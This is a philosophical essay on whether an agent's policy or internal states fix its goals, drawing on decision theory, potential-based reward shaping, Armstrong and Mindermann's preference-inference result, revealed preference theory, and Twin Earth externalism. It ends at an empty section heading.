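Now let $E$ be any evidence whose likelihood in each state, $P(E \mid s)$, both of them assess alike. By Bayes' theorem, B's expected utility for an act after learning $E$ is

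$$\frac{1}{P_B(E)}\sum_s p_B(s)\,P(E \mid s)\,u_B(a,s) = \frac{1}{P_B(E)}\sum_s p_A(s)\,P(E \mid s)\,u_A(a,s).$$

The right-hand side is A's expected utility for the same act after learning $E$, multiplied by $P_A(E)/P_B(E)$. That factor is positive and the same for both acts, so A and B always rank the acts in the same order. They could rank them differently if they disagreed about what the evidence meant. If B had thought the forecaster was guessing, she would have kept her probability of 3/4 and taken the umbrella, while A left hers behind.

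Probability and utility affect a choice only through their product, so thinking that rain is unlikely has the same effect as caring little about what happens if it rains. We can take any agent who maximises expected utility, replace her probabilities with any others that rule out the same states, and adjust her utilities so that she makes the same choices.

A and B would still behave differently if each had a button that was certain to make it rain. A would press the button and take her umbrella, since that gives her 6 instead of 5. B would not press it, because that would give her 4 instead of 5. B would press it too only if she cared what the weather would have been otherwise. If she values having an umbrella in the rain at 4 when it would have rained anyway, but at 12 when it would have been sunny, pressing the button is worth ¾ × 4 + ¼ × 12 = 6 to her, as it is to A.

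Conversation raises a similar problem. If somebody asks how likely rain is, A, who is honest, answers "one half". B must give the same answer to keep the same policy, although she believes something else, so she must want to say those words more than she wants to be honest. We can always adjust her utilities in this way, but her goals become stranger with each adjustment. Two people who want different things can easily make the same choices about umbrellas, but they can make the same choices in every possible situation only if one of them has goals that nobody we know has.

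### Reward functions that recommend the same behaviour

Goals can also be hard to recover from behaviour when there is no doubt about the agent's beliefs. In reinforcement learning, we can change a reward function $R$ to

$$R' = R + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

without changing which policies are best. Here $s$ is the state the agent leaves and $s'$ the state it enters. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, is how much a reward counts if it comes one step later. The potential $\Phi$ can be any function that gives each state a number, provided the numbers stay within some limit. Computer scientists call this change potential shaping.

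Suppose a mouse in its nest can stay there or go into a tunnel. From the tunnel, it can return to the nest or go on to a larder, where the episode ends. It gets a reward of 8 for reaching the larder and nothing for any other move. Let $\gamma$ be 1/2, and let the potential be 1 in the nest, 6 in the tunnel and 0 in the larder.

| Move | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in the nest | 0 | ½ × 1 − 1 = −½ |
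| Nest to tunnel | 0 | ½ × 6 − 1 = 2 |
| Tunnel to nest | 0 | ½ × 1 − 6 = −5½ |
| Tunnel to larder | 8 | 8 + ½ × 0 − 6 = 2 |

Under the original rewards, going straight to the larder is worth 0 + ½ × 8 = 4, and waiting one step first is worth ¼ × 8 = 2. Under the shaped rewards, going straight there is worth 2 + ½ × 2 = 3, and waiting first is worth −½ + ½ × 2 + ¼ × 2 = 1. Shaping lowers the value of both routes by 1, the potential of the nest. In general, each move adds the potential of the state it enters and the next move subtracts it again, so only the potential of the starting state remains. Every policy therefore loses the same amount, and their ranking stays the same.

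The cancellation doesn't depend on the layout of the rooms, so we could move the mouse to any number of new burrows without finding out whether it likes tunnels or only what lies beyond them. If we offered it a tunnel with no larder, the reward for entering would not tempt it, because it would later lose as much, after discounting, as it had gained.

Abel and Ho compare shaping, which adds extra rewards, to setting oneself intermediate goals. A runner who hopes to finish the Boston marathon in under four hours might try to beat her previous day's time. She also has to dislike getting slower, or her best plan would be to improve and get worse repeatedly. Andrew Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that added rewards may change the best policy if they are not a difference in potentials.

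Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) point out in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that several reward functions often fit even an infinite amount of data equally well. They work out how much ambiguity remains for different kinds of data, such as expert demonstrations and comparisons between pairs of trajectories, and how much it matters for a given use. Someone who wants to predict where the mouse will go can use either column of the table.

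### Agents who may be irrational

The agents discussed so far pursue their goals without mistakes. Real people forget things, plan badly and give in to temptation, so an observer who wants to infer their goals must also work out how they fall short. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe an agent as a pair consisting of a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$. The planner turns a reward function into a policy and includes all of the agent's rationality and biases. They assume that the observer knows the agent's policy $\pi$ completely and only wants to find the pair behind it. A pair fits the policy if $p(R) = \pi$.

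Every reward function fits every policy $\pi$, given a suitable planner, because the planner can be one that produces $\pi$ whatever reward function it gets. For example, many pairs of planner and reward function fit the play of a woman who plays chess well but often blunders when she is tired.

| Reward function | Planner | What she would be like |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for each move she makes, 0 for any other | Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | She wants to make exactly these moves, blunders included |
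| −1 for each move she makes, 0 for any other | Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | She hates these moves and always picks what she hates most |
| 0 for everything | Indifferent: produces these moves whatever the reward | She wants nothing |

We would naturally say instead that she wants to win and plans well unless she is tired. But if a planner $p$ and a reward function $R$ fit her behaviour, so do $-p$ and $-R$, where $-p$ responds to every reward function as $p$ would respond to its negative. Under $-p$ and $-R$, she wants to lose and is very bad at it, except when she is tired and sometimes makes a mistake that helps her lose.

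Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simpler theory, as scientists often do when theories fit the data equally well, does not help us choose between pairs. They measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of it. We can compute the policy from any pair that fits in one short step, by applying the planner to the reward function, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy. Each pair in the table takes only a few instructions to construct from the policy, so all three are about as simple as a pair can be. Changing the signs also takes only a short instruction, so a pair in which the agent wants to lose is about as simple as one in which it wants to win. The result assumes a reasonable programming language, in which these operations are short, because in a contrived language a single symbol could stand for the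 right pair.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the pair we would find reasonable is more complex than the three in the table. Their evidence is that human biases are intricate. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable planner would have to include the size of each such effect. Even if the conjecture is false, simplicity would not single out the reasonable pair, which could at best tie with the other three.

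One reply is that attributing goals makes behaviour much easier to describe. When two hockey teams change ends, everybody starts skating the other way, and it saves a lot of words to say that each team still wants to score. Stuart Armstrong has answered that dividing an agent in the way that makes it easiest to describe probably won't separate its preferences from everything else, though he treats this as a matter for investigation. The hockey example shows that attributing goals can shorten a description, but it doesn't show that those goals would be the right ones.

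Mistakes about a person's goals could be harmful. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to an assistant that has to serve someone without assuming anything about how rational she is. Whatever the assistant does, there is some reward function that fits her behaviour and by which the assistant falls short of the best it could have done by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

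Yet people judge one another's goals all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that we share assumptions we did not learn from observation alone, for example that someone who fails at something she could have done did not necessarily want to fail. They call these normative assumptions and compare the problem to David Hume's claim that no description of what is implies what ought to be. The comparison is loose, because what someone wants is itself a fact about her. The assumptions may simply be true beliefs about how people work.

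### A goal for every system

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, keep the assumption of rationality but let the agent's beliefs vary as freely as its goals. They start from a system's complete policy, which may be partly random. An observer then imagines an environment for the system and a success signal that the system cannot see. McGregor and colleagues call this pair a teleo-environment. The environment represents the system's beliefs about the world, which may be false, and the signal represents its goal. A policy is optimal for a teleo-environment if no other policy is more likely to achieve success at least once. If the system's policy is optimal, the observer can consistently treat the system as a rational agent with those beliefs and that goal.

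Every system passes this test, because in an environment where success never occurs, all policies have zero probability of success and so all are optimal. This interpretation is trivial, so we might ask for one on which the system's policy is the *only* optimal policy. McGregor and colleagues prove that such an interpretation exists if and only if the policy is deterministic, meaning that it involves no randomness.

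A random policy cannot be the only optimal one because it amounts to a mixture of deterministic policies, which must also be optimal if the mixture is. For the other half of the theorem, McGregor, timorl and Virgo, in *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), construct an environment in which any departure from the system's policy makes success impossible. A traffic light, for example, would be a rational agent that wants some unspecified thing and believes that showing green out of turn would permanently prevent it from getting that thing. Success has to remain uncertain throughout, because if the system were sure it had already succeeded, all its later actions would be equally good.

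The theorem concerns the uniqueness of the policy given the goal and beliefs, and does not make the goal and beliefs unique given the policy. McGregor and colleagues note that many teleo-environments, which can be of very different kinds, may single out the same policy. The classic theorems of decision theory leave much less undetermined. For instance, when an agent's preferences over gambles satisfy John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's axioms, they fix her utilities except for the choice of zero and unit. But those theorems take the agent's preferences as given, while McGregor and colleagues start only from behaviour. Citing the philosopher Daniel Hausman, they note that we must know what an agent believes to infer her preferences from her choices, and must know something about her values to infer her beliefs.

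Watching the system learn doesn't narrow down its goals much either. If a pair of beliefs and goals fits its policy now, an updated pair will fit after the next input. The update follows Bayes' theorem, except that the observer also supposes the system has not yet succeeded. That assumption is reasonable for an agent that needs to succeed only once, because nothing it does after succeeding matters.

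A random policy can be uniquely optimal for an agent with limited abilities. Suppose a driver has to take the second of two identical turnings but can't remember whether she has passed the first. She takes the wrong one if she always turns and misses both if she never does. If she turns with probability 1/2, she takes the right one a quarter of the time, and no other policy without memory does as well. McGregor and colleagues use a version of this "absent-minded driver" problem to show that their theorem fails for some restricted classes of policies.

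McGregor and colleagues study what it takes to treat something *as if* it were an agent and leave open whether real agency requires more, so their theorem does not imply that traffic lights want things. They also doubt that it would often be useful to explain a real agent's behaviour by saying it believes that any other behaviour would ruin its chances of reaching its goal. But the theorem does show that having a goal can't just be a matter of behaving optimally for some goal and some beliefs, because then everything would have one.

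### Access to the agent's internals

An observer who could look inside the agent would know more than its policy, but Armstrong argues that she would still need assumptions. He distinguishes knowing an agent's inputs and outputs, knowing its algorithm, and knowing which parts of that algorithm are its beliefs, preferences and means of selecting actions. If somebody replaced every name in a robot's source code with a random string, we could still see that one module sends information to another, but we would have to decide for ourselves which module to label "preferences".

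Several labellings may fit the same code. If the modules for beliefs and preferences both receive observations and both feed into the action selector, we can swap their labels without changing the diagram. We can also redraw the boundaries between modules. At the extreme, the action selector takes up nearly the whole agent, and the beliefs and preferences only pass information along, much like the indifferent planner in the chess example. A simplicity criterion favours this division because it has fewer boundaries to specify.

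Suppose a robot uses one number in its memory to decide whether to take an umbrella. The number starts at 1. Each time evidence comes in, the robot multiplies the number by how much more likely that evidence is in rain than in sun, and it takes the umbrella whenever the number is above 2/3. We can read the number as the odds of rain, in which case the robot starts with even odds, like A, and has A's utilities. We can also read the odds of rain as three times the number, in which case the robot starts with a 3/4 probability of rain and has B's utilities. Knowing everything about the mechanism does not settle whether the robot is more like A or B.

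*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (Biehl and Virgo, 2022) proposes a constraint on the labels for a standard model of action under incomplete information. An interpretation must assign a belief to each of the machine's internal states, and when an input moves the machine into a new state, the belief assigned to that state must be the one Bayes' theorem requires. The machine's outputs must also be the best actions given its beliefs and goal. This excludes many arbitrary interpretations, but it allows both interpretations of the umbrella robot, because multiplying all the odds by three does not affect how evidence should change them.

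Armstrong suggests adding assumptions about what preferences are like, for example that they change much more slowly than beliefs. For humans, we could add that sudden changes in preference tend to accompany personal crises, and that red faces and shouting indicate anger. He hopes a few such assumptions might be enough to sort a brain into plausible parts, but he also takes seriously the possibility that beliefs, preferences and biases are too entangled to separate.

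Someone discussing the argument with Armstrong suggested a more radical possibility, that no part of the robot corresponds to its preferences and that preferences are only something onlookers calculate from many parts at once. Armstrong agreed that preferences are a way of interpreting the robot. They could still be real. A country's average income is also calculated from many facts, and it can be higher in one year than in another. But if two equally good calculations give different answers, there may be no fact about which of them gives the robot's real preferences.

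### Whether this refutes supervenience

These results concern underdetermination, in which several incompatible attributions of goals fit the evidence equally well. A counterexample to the supervenience of goals on policy would need two chess players with the same policy and really different goals, so a list of a thousand goals that fit one player is not by itself a counterexample. An interpretivist can say that the player's goals are partly indeterminate, and that the goals of anyone with the same policy are indeterminate in the same way.

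Often the attributions are different ways of writing the same goal. Abel and Ho compare reward functions to sentences. "Rex chased the cat" and "The cat was chased by Rex" differ in grammar but describe the same event. They take a reward function's meaning to be the preferences over policies that it expresses, so on their view potential shaping changes its form but not its meaning.

This is convincing for the mouse, as long as the shaped rewards are only an observer's description of it. Changing the sign seems equally harmless in many cases. One chess program might give high scores to positions that are good for it and choose the highest-scoring move, while another gives high scores to bad positions and chooses the lowest-scoring move. We wouldn't say the second program is trying to lose.

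Abel and Ho's proposal is less convincing for A and B. The two women rank the available policies in the same order, so judged by their preferences over policies, they have the same goal. But when carrying an umbrella, A would rather have rain than sun, and B would rather have sun. Their utilities differ in more than scale, because a change of scale, such as from Celsius to Fahrenheit, never reverses the order of two values. If a goal is a preference about outcomes, A and B have different goals, but their beliefs keep the difference from showing in how they rank policies.

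Someone who thinks that A and B really differ needs to say how. The difference might lie in how each would feel about the weather, what she pictures when she thinks about a good day, or how her mind stores the information. Suppose we build two robots, one of which stores A's probabilities and utilities in separate parts of its memory and the other B's. No input would make them act differently. But if an engineer set the stored probability of rain to 1/2 in both, A's robot would take an umbrella and B's would not, because B's robot would value taking the umbrella at 6 and going without at 8. The robot with a single number has no separate parts for the engineer to change in this way, so there may be nothing that makes it like one of them and unlike the other.

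The engineer's test is some evidence that the two robots have different goals, but only if the same number means the same probability in both. A sceptic could say that B's robot uses a different code, in which "3/4" stands for a probability of one half. Its utilities would then be in code too, and the two robots would believe and want the same things. Both the sceptic and those who read the numbers in the ordinary way need a reason for their reading.

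Representation can also matter when two goals are equivalent. Abel and Ho compare somebody who wants to eat out less with somebody who wants to cook at home more. The second goal may be easier to plan for, since starting with one dish is easier than thinking of all the restaurants to avoid. McGregor and colleagues similarly note that somebody may believe that a jar holds seven biscuits without believing that the number of biscuits squared is 49. They suspect that such differences help to explain patterns of delay and error. If so, the differences may show up in behaviour, provided we include how long an agent takes and what mistakes it makes.

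### Revealed preference

Economists and philosophers have argued about whether preferences are anything more than patterns of choice. In 1938, the economist Paul Samuelson introduced what became revealed preference theory. On the behavioural version of the theory, to prefer coffee to tea is just to be disposed to choose coffee over tea, so two people who would always make the same choices must have the same preferences. In *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, Beck (2024) finds it surprising that the theory has lasted so long despite philosophers' criticism, and notes that some philosophers have recently begun to defend it.

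Hausman, one of the critics, holds that a preference is a subjective ranking of alternatives that takes into account everything the agent considers relevant. In his view, preferences cause choices only in combination with beliefs. A customer who prefers coffee may order tea because she wrongly thinks the café has run out of coffee. We cannot infer her preference from her choice unless we know about her mistake.

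Hausman also argues from game theory. Suppose one player moves first, and the other then chooses among the remaining outcomes. To decide on a move, the first player has to consider how much she would like each of these outcomes, although she will never choose among them. If she could only have preferences among things she can choose, she would have none here, and we could not define the game. He adds that revealed preference theory would make explanations trivial, because if preferring something just meant that David would choose it, we would learn nothing from hearing that he chose it because he preferred it.

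The café and the game count against a theory based on choices that people actually face, but they are less of a problem for one based on complete policies. The customer would order coffee if the waiter told her there was some, and the first player would pick her favourite outcome if somebody let her choose. A and B are a better case for Hausman, because we can adjust B's utilities so that both would respond to any such offer in the same way.

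Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, answers the complaint about trivial explanations by rejecting the view of explanation behind it. She argues that a defender of revealed preference can explain choices by unifying them, or bringing many facts under a few patterns, without looking for causes. Saying that David prefers trains to planes could then explain his choice by showing that it fits the same pattern as twenty other journeys. This is a plausible account of how economists use preferences, but if A and B always chose alike, B's preferences would unify those journeys just as well as A's.

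Thoma's *In defence of revealed preference theory* (2020) answers the objection about beliefs more directly. She argues that the theory needs to refer to mental states only to describe the options an agent chooses between, and that preference itself can still be a matter of behaviour. The customer who orders tea did not see herself as choosing between coffee and tea, so we cannot infer from her order which she prefers.

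The same idea applies to the umbrellas. A takes an umbrella believing that the chance of rain is one in two, and B takes one believing that it is three in four. Because they see their options differently, the same behaviour can reveal different preferences. This may be a good defence of what economists do, but it does not support the claim that goals supervene on the policy, because it uses beliefs as well as behaviour to fix preferences. For behaviour alone to fix preferences in this way, it would also have to fix beliefs, but A and B behave alike despite having different beliefs.

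Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, go further than Thoma's limited mentalism. They argue that preferences and beliefs are real phenomena, like electrons and electromagnetic fields, and that this view fits the best scientific practice. Physicists infer electrons from the traces they leave in instruments, but electrons are distinct from those traces. If preferences are like electrons, choices are evidence of what people want but do not constitute it. Thoma writes in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory* that most philosophers who study decision theory agree that preferences are mental states that cannot be reduced to choices.

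The comparison with electrons better supports the claim that preferences are real than any claim about what a particular person prefers. Physicists accept electrons because theories that include them explain the evidence better than theories that don't. But A's preferences and beliefs explain the decision to take an umbrella exactly as well as B's do. A mentalist can therefore say that the two women want different things, but needs evidence other than their choices.

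Whether A and B want different things could matter to other people even if it never affected what A and B did. Suppose a friend is packing a bag for one of them and thinks the probability of rain is 1/2. She wants to do what is best by the owner's values but trusts her own opinion about the weather. For A, she should pack the umbrella, because taking it is worth 5 and going without is worth 4. For B, she should leave it out, because taking it is worth 6 and going without is worth 8. An economist who only wants to predict umbrella sales can treat A and B as the same customer, but the friend needs to know whose bag she is packing, and watching what they do would never tell her.

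## Whether agents with identical brains can want different things

An engineer could tell the two umbrella robots apart by the numbers stored in them. If two agents had identical brains, she would find no such difference. If those agents could still want different things, neither internal states nor the narrow policy would fix an agent's goals.

### Twin Earth

Putnam (1975), in *The meaning of 'meaning'*, imagined a planet called Twin Earth that is almost exactly like ours. The liquid in its lakes and seas tastes like water and quenches thirst, but it is not H2O. It has a long, complicated chemical formula that Putnam abbreviates to XYZ. In 1750, nobody on either planet knows enough chemistry to tell the two liquids apart. Oscar, who lives on Earth, has an exact duplicate on Twin Earth, and each of them calls the liquid in his planet's lakes "water".

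According to Putnam, the twins refer to different liquids when they say "water". When people point to a glass and say "this is water", they mean the word to cover whatever is the same liquid as most of what they and their neighbours have called "water". Finding out whether something is the same liquid may take a lot of science, so Oscar can be wrong about it. If a spaceship had brought him a jug of XYZ, he would have called it "water" and been wrong, whereas his twin would have been right to call it that, because "water" is the word for XYZ in the twin's language.

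Suppose each twin wants what he would call a glass of water. Oscar wants H2O and his twin wants XYZ. If somebody switched the glasses, neither would get what he wanted, although both would drink and be content. Similarly, a collector who wants a Rembrandt doesn't get what he wanted if a dealer sells him a perfect forgery, even if he enjoys it for the rest of his life.

Putnam's conclusion was about the meaning of words, and he described the twins as in the same psychological state. McGinn and Tyler Burge extended his conclusion to what people think and want. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About the Mind* explains, we report an attitude with a sentence inside another sentence, as in "Oscar hopes that there is water in the jug". Philosophers commonly take the meaning of the inner sentence to be the content of the attitude. On this view, if the twins mean different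 things by "there is water in the jug", they also hope for different things.

The twins would choose different liquids if they knew more chemistry. Suppose a chemist offers each of them a labelled glass of H2O and a labelled glass of XYZ, and truthfully tells him which liquid is in his lakes. Oscar will take the H2O and his twin the XYZ. Their narrow policies are still the same, and they choose differently because the chemist has told them different things. If the twin had heard exactly what Oscar heard, he would have taken the H2O by mistake.

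The argument from causal role does not rule out such a pair, because the twins' beliefs differ along with their desires. Oscar thinks the jug contains H2O (though he doesn't know it by that name), and his twin thinks it contains XYZ. Unlike A and B, the twins can match each other in every situation while having only an ordinary desire for a drink.

### The arthritis case

*Individualism and the mental* (Burge, 1979) describes a man who has had arthritis for years. He knows a good deal about it, such as that it stiffens joints, but also thinks it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him this is impossible, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The man is surprised, but he accepts the correction and asks what might be wrong with his thigh.

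Burge then imagines the same man growing up in a community where doctors and dictionaries also use the word "arthritis" for various other rheumatoid ailments. Up to his visit to the doctor, the man's body goes through exactly the same events. He has the same pains, hears the same words and has the same dispositions to behave. But nobody in this community uses "arthritis" to mean arthritis, and it is hard to see how he could have picked up the idea. Burge concludes that the man has no beliefs about arthritis. When he says that he has "arthritis" in his thigh, he expresses a different belief, which may be true.

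In both communities, the man wants to be rid of what he calls his arthritis. Suppose a drug heals all his joints but does nothing for his thigh. In the first community he has got what he wanted, even if he doesn't realise it until he talks to his doctor. In the second he hasn't, because the ailment in his thigh is one of the things he wanted to be rid of.

We can now set out the argument for desires in general.

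1. Two agents can be internal duplicates and live in different surroundings.
2. Their desires can have different satisfaction conditions, meaning that the world would have to be different ways for each of them to get what he wants.
3. Desires with different satisfaction conditions are different desires.
4. Therefore, desires do not supervene on internal states.

The conclusion is compatible with desires being in the head. Donald Davidson compared mental states with sunburn, which is on the skin but counts as sunburn only if the sun caused it. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Foundations of Mind*, Burge corrected Putnam's claim that meanings "just ain't in the head". Burge's view is that they are in the head, but that the outside world helps determine which meanings they are.

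### Whether the twins are alike inside

Oscar's body is mostly water, so a twin who grew up drinking XYZ could not be his exact duplicate. Putnam has other examples that avoid this problem. In one, people on Twin Earth make their pots and pans out of molybdenum, which they call "aluminium". If Oscar and his twin know nothing about metals and each wants what he calls an "aluminium" pan, they want pans made of different metals. Water is the more familiar example, and we can keep using it as long as we remember that another example could replace it.

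Brie Gertler objects more generally that nobody has adequately defined "internal". She argues that any definition misclassifies some views that are clearly internalist or clearly externalist. For example, suppose internal properties are physical properties that do not depend on anything outside the body. Descartes, whom many people consider a typical internalist, would not count as one, because he thought the mind was not physical. Gertler recommends that philosophers drop the debate and turn to better-defined questions.

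This is a problem for classifying philosophers, but less of one for the question about goals. We can ask whether two agents with identical brains could want different things without deciding whether Descartes was an internalist. Exactly where we draw the boundary also matters little. Andy Clark and David Chalmers describe Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and relies on a notebook for facts he would otherwise forget, and argue that the notebook contains some of his beliefs. If they are right, we can give Otto a twin with an identical notebook and still put different liquids in their lakes. The argument fails only if the boundary also includes the lakes, or the people who decide how to use the word "arthritis".

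### Whether the twins' desires differ

Tim Crane denies that Burge's patient has different concepts in the two communities, because the man's dispositions are the same in both. Crane thinks the man lacks the concept of arthritis in either case and instead has his own concept, which also covers ailments in the thigh. On this view, he wants the same cure wherever he lives.

Crane's reason is weak, because it assumes that a person's dispositions settle which concepts he has, which externalists deny. But his interpretation is possible, and Burge needs a reason to reject it. One reason is that the patient accepts his doctor's correction. If the patient had been using his own concept, he could have replied that he did have the condition he meant and that the doctor just used the word differently. *Incorrect understanding and concept possession* (2004) finds Burge's own answer to this kind of objection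 unconvincing, but argues that no alternative concept matches the patient's misunderstanding.

Sawyer (2003), in *Conceptual Errors and Social Externalism*, points out that interpretations like Crane's require us to reinterpret much of what people say. She also argues that the case for externalism does not depend on people who misunderstand words. In a later example of Burge's, a man who can recognise sofas perfectly well begins to suspect that they are really works of art or religious objects. His internal duplicate lives in a place where the things that look like sofas really are such objects, and would collapse if anyone sat on them. Suppose each man orders one for a chapel. The first has ordered a piece of furniture, despite his odd theory about it, and the second has ordered a religious object or a work of art.

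Twin Earth allows a similar internalist reply. The twins could share one concept that covers both liquids, so that either liquid would satisfy either twin's desire. Farkas, in *Does Twin Earth Rest on a Mistake?*, calls this the natural way to resist a related example about a man who sees either small shadows or cracks. Putnam would answer that people in 1750 already meant to talk about a liquid with an underlying nature they had yet to discover. That is plausible for water, but when people learned that they had been calling two different minerals "jade", they did not conclude that one of them wasn't jade.

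Robert Cummins argues that we need empirical research, not thought experiments, to find out what beliefs are. Ron Mallon and other experimental philosophers object that people from different cultures have different intuitions about cases like Oscar's. But what Putnam says about Oscar resembles what we say about ordinary people. Putnam admits that he can't tell an elm from a beech. If he had ordered an elm and the nursery had sent a beech, he would have had grounds for complaint, even though someone else would have had to point out the mistake. So it is reasonable to think that what we want can depend on what other people know. But if another culture did not hold the nursery to his order, there might be no further fact about which tree he really wanted.

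Paul Boghossian's Dry Earth is a harder case. Its inhabitants are our internal duplicates, but the clear liquid they seem to find in their lakes and taps is an illusion. One of them wants a glass of what she calls water. Gabriel Segal argues that externalists can say only two things about her. They may say that any liquid with the right look and taste would give her what she wants, but it seems arbitrary to say this about her when they deny it about Oscar. Or they may say that nothing could give her what she wants, which is hard to believe when she only wants a drink.

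In *What Externalists Should Say About Dry Earth*, Korman (2006) defends the first answer. He takes externalism to be a view about natural kinds, such as H2O, whose samples all share a basic physical makeup, so it implies nothing about what a word means when there turns out to be no such kind. Korman thinks speakers tacitly intend "water" to follow a set of conditionals. If the liquid around them all has one composition, the word covers only liquid of that composition. If every lake has a different composition, it covers anything that seems like water. If there is no liquid at all, it covers anything with the features that people believed water to have. Korman therefore thinks that if the illusion ended and a clear liquid began to rain on Dry Earth, people would be right to say that they had water at last.

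This is a good answer to Segal, but it also means that Oscar, his twin and the woman on Dry Earth have the same conditionals in mind. Their surroundings determine only which conditional applies. So perhaps all three want the same thing in some other sense.

### Narrow content

Many philosophers accept that the twins' desires differ in wide content, but hold that these desires also have narrow content, which internal duplicates share whatever their surroundings. If so, we could classify desires by either kind of content, and the premise that different satisfaction conditions make different desires would be true only if we classify them by wide content.

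Jerry Fodor argued that psychology needs narrow content because the twins do the same things for the same reasons. An astronaut on the Moon can lift a weight that someone on Earth cannot, but this doesn't make her stronger. We have to compare their strength in the same place. Similarly, Oscar gets H2O from his jug and his twin gets XYZ, but each would get what the other gets if they changed places. So their desires have the same power to produce behaviour.

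Burge replied that we often identify causal powers by what something does in its normal environment. A heart pumps blood, and we would distinguish it from an organ that pumps waste, even if a surgeon could swap them. Crawford (2003), in *Relational Properties, Causal Powers and Psychological Laws*, agrees with Fodor that the twins belong to the same psychological kind, and that the differences Putnam and Burge describe do not affect causal powers. But he thinks some psychological relations to the outside world could affect them.

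Another reason to want narrow content is that people can fail to recognise that two of their thoughts are about the same thing. In Saul Kripke's example, Pierre grows up in France believing that a city he calls "Londres" is pretty. He later moves to an ugly part of London, learns English from his neighbours, and never realises that it is the same city. Suppose he longs to live in Londres and longs to leave London. He cannot satisfy both desires, but he isn't irrational. To understand why he is packing his bags, we need to know how he thinks of the city as well as which city it is.

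Fodor proposed that a narrow content is a function from contexts to wide contents. If $n$ is the narrow content of the twins' wish,

$$n(\text{Earth}) = \text{having a glass of H2O}, \qquad n(\text{Twin Earth}) = \text{having a glass of XYZ}.$$

The context has to include the place where the agent acquired the thought. If somebody moved Oscar to Twin Earth overnight, he would still want H2O in the morning.

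Such functions exist if an agent's internal states and surroundings together fix its goals, because we can hold the internal states constant and vary the surroundings. But we can also hold the ink on a dollar bill constant and vary who printed it, and nobody would call the resulting function a kind of money. Robert Stalnaker made a similar objection to Fodor. A belief's content should make it true in some circumstances and false in others, but Fodor's function doesn't do this until we add a context, so Stalnaker concluded that it isn't content at all. By the same reasoning, a person couldn't want it either, because no drink satisfies the function without a context. Fodor later gave up the idea that psychology needs narrow content.

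Chalmers and Frank Jackson use two-dimensional semantics to give narrow content its own satisfaction conditions. Chalmers distinguishes two questions about a possible situation. We can take for granted that water is H2O and ask whether the lakes *would* have contained water if they had contained XYZ. They would not. Or we can suppose that our own lakes *do* contain XYZ and ask whether they contain water. In that case they do, and water is XYZ. Chalmers calls this second approach considering a situation as actual. The table applies both questions to Oscar's wish that his glass contain water, with "lakes" standing for all the liquid he grew up with.

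| Situation | Does he get his wish, if water is H2O? | Does he get his wish, if we consider the situation as actual? |
|---|---|---|
| H2O in the lakes and in the glass | Yes | Yes |
| XYZ in the lakes and in the glass | No | Yes |
| XYZ in the lakes, H2O in the glass | Yes | No |
| H2O in the lakes, sulphuric acid in the glass | No | No |

The middle column gives the wide content of Oscar's wish. His twin's wish has a different wide content, but both twins share the last column, so it is plausibly narrow content. The last column also answers Stalnaker's objection, because it gives the situations in which the wish comes true. However, we have to describe each situation without words such as "water" that could refer to different things for different twins, and we may not have enough other words to do so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it is also unclear whether the method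 works for animals. A thirsty dog wants something, but it is difficult to say what the dog would conclude if it considered a situation as actual.

Juhani Yli-Vakkuri and John Hawthorne have argued against narrow content in general. They grant that we can assign contents to thoughts so that internal duplicates always match, but they doubt that any such assignment would be useful. To be useful, the content assigned to a thought should at least have the same truth value as the thought. Suppose two duplicates sit in identical offices, each thinking "I am in room 250", and only one of them is right. Their thoughts have the same narrow content, so that content can be true or false only relative to a person, and also to a time, because the person might move to another room.

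Even that isn't enough for Mirror Man, whose brain has two halves that are mirror images of each other. Each half contains a thought that he would express as "Kit is human". One thought refers to a person on his left and is true, while the other refers to a wax model on his right and is false. Both thoughts belong to the same person at the same time, and they are alike in every other way inside him, so their narrow contents must be the same too. Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne argue that handling every such example would require making truth relative to something like the individual thought, which they find unattractive.

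Defenders have several replies. Chalmers suggests that mirror images are not exact duplicates, and Anandi Hattiangadi suggests that Mirror Man is in effect two agents. Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne have other examples that avoid these replies. Defenders can also assign a narrow content to the whole person instead of to each thought, and Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne concede that some of their objections to this are not decisive. Chalmers also suggests that content might depend on which particular thoughts a person has, as well as on what those thoughts are like internally. This could still be a form of internalism, but exact duplicates could differ in what they want, so goals would not supervene on internal states in the relevant sense.

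### What a narrow goal would be

Describing the twins' shared goal as having some of "the clear, drinkable liquid around here" doesn't capture what they share, because "around here" refers to a different place for each twin. It also fails for Oscar on his first morning on Twin Earth, when the liquid around him is XYZ but he still wants H2O. A better description would be "the clear liquid I have been drinking all my life". This is still not completely narrow, since Oscar could have a twin whose language uses "liquid" for a very fine powder. Perhaps we could replace each such word with a further description, but we might run out of words that do not depend on the speaker's surroundings.

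Descriptions like this suit some desires better than others. Most people who ask for water are thirsty and would accept anything that was safe and tasted right, so the description may accurately state what they want. A woman who has lost her dog wants that particular dog. She might describe him as the brown dog that sleeps in her kitchen, but if a neighbour put another brown dog there, she would still not have her dog back. She could instead say "the dog I have lived with for six years", but her twin could say the same and want a different dog.

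Suppose two brothers each want to be king. In one sense they have the same goal, and knowing it might be enough to predict how each would behave at court. But they are directed at different outcomes, which is why they may go to war. The twins share a goal in the same sense. It helps to explain why both reach for the jug, but it does not specify which liquid either of them is trying to get. If a goal is the state of affairs that an agent is directed at, the twins have different goals, unless all they want is to quench their thirst.

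### Moving without noticing

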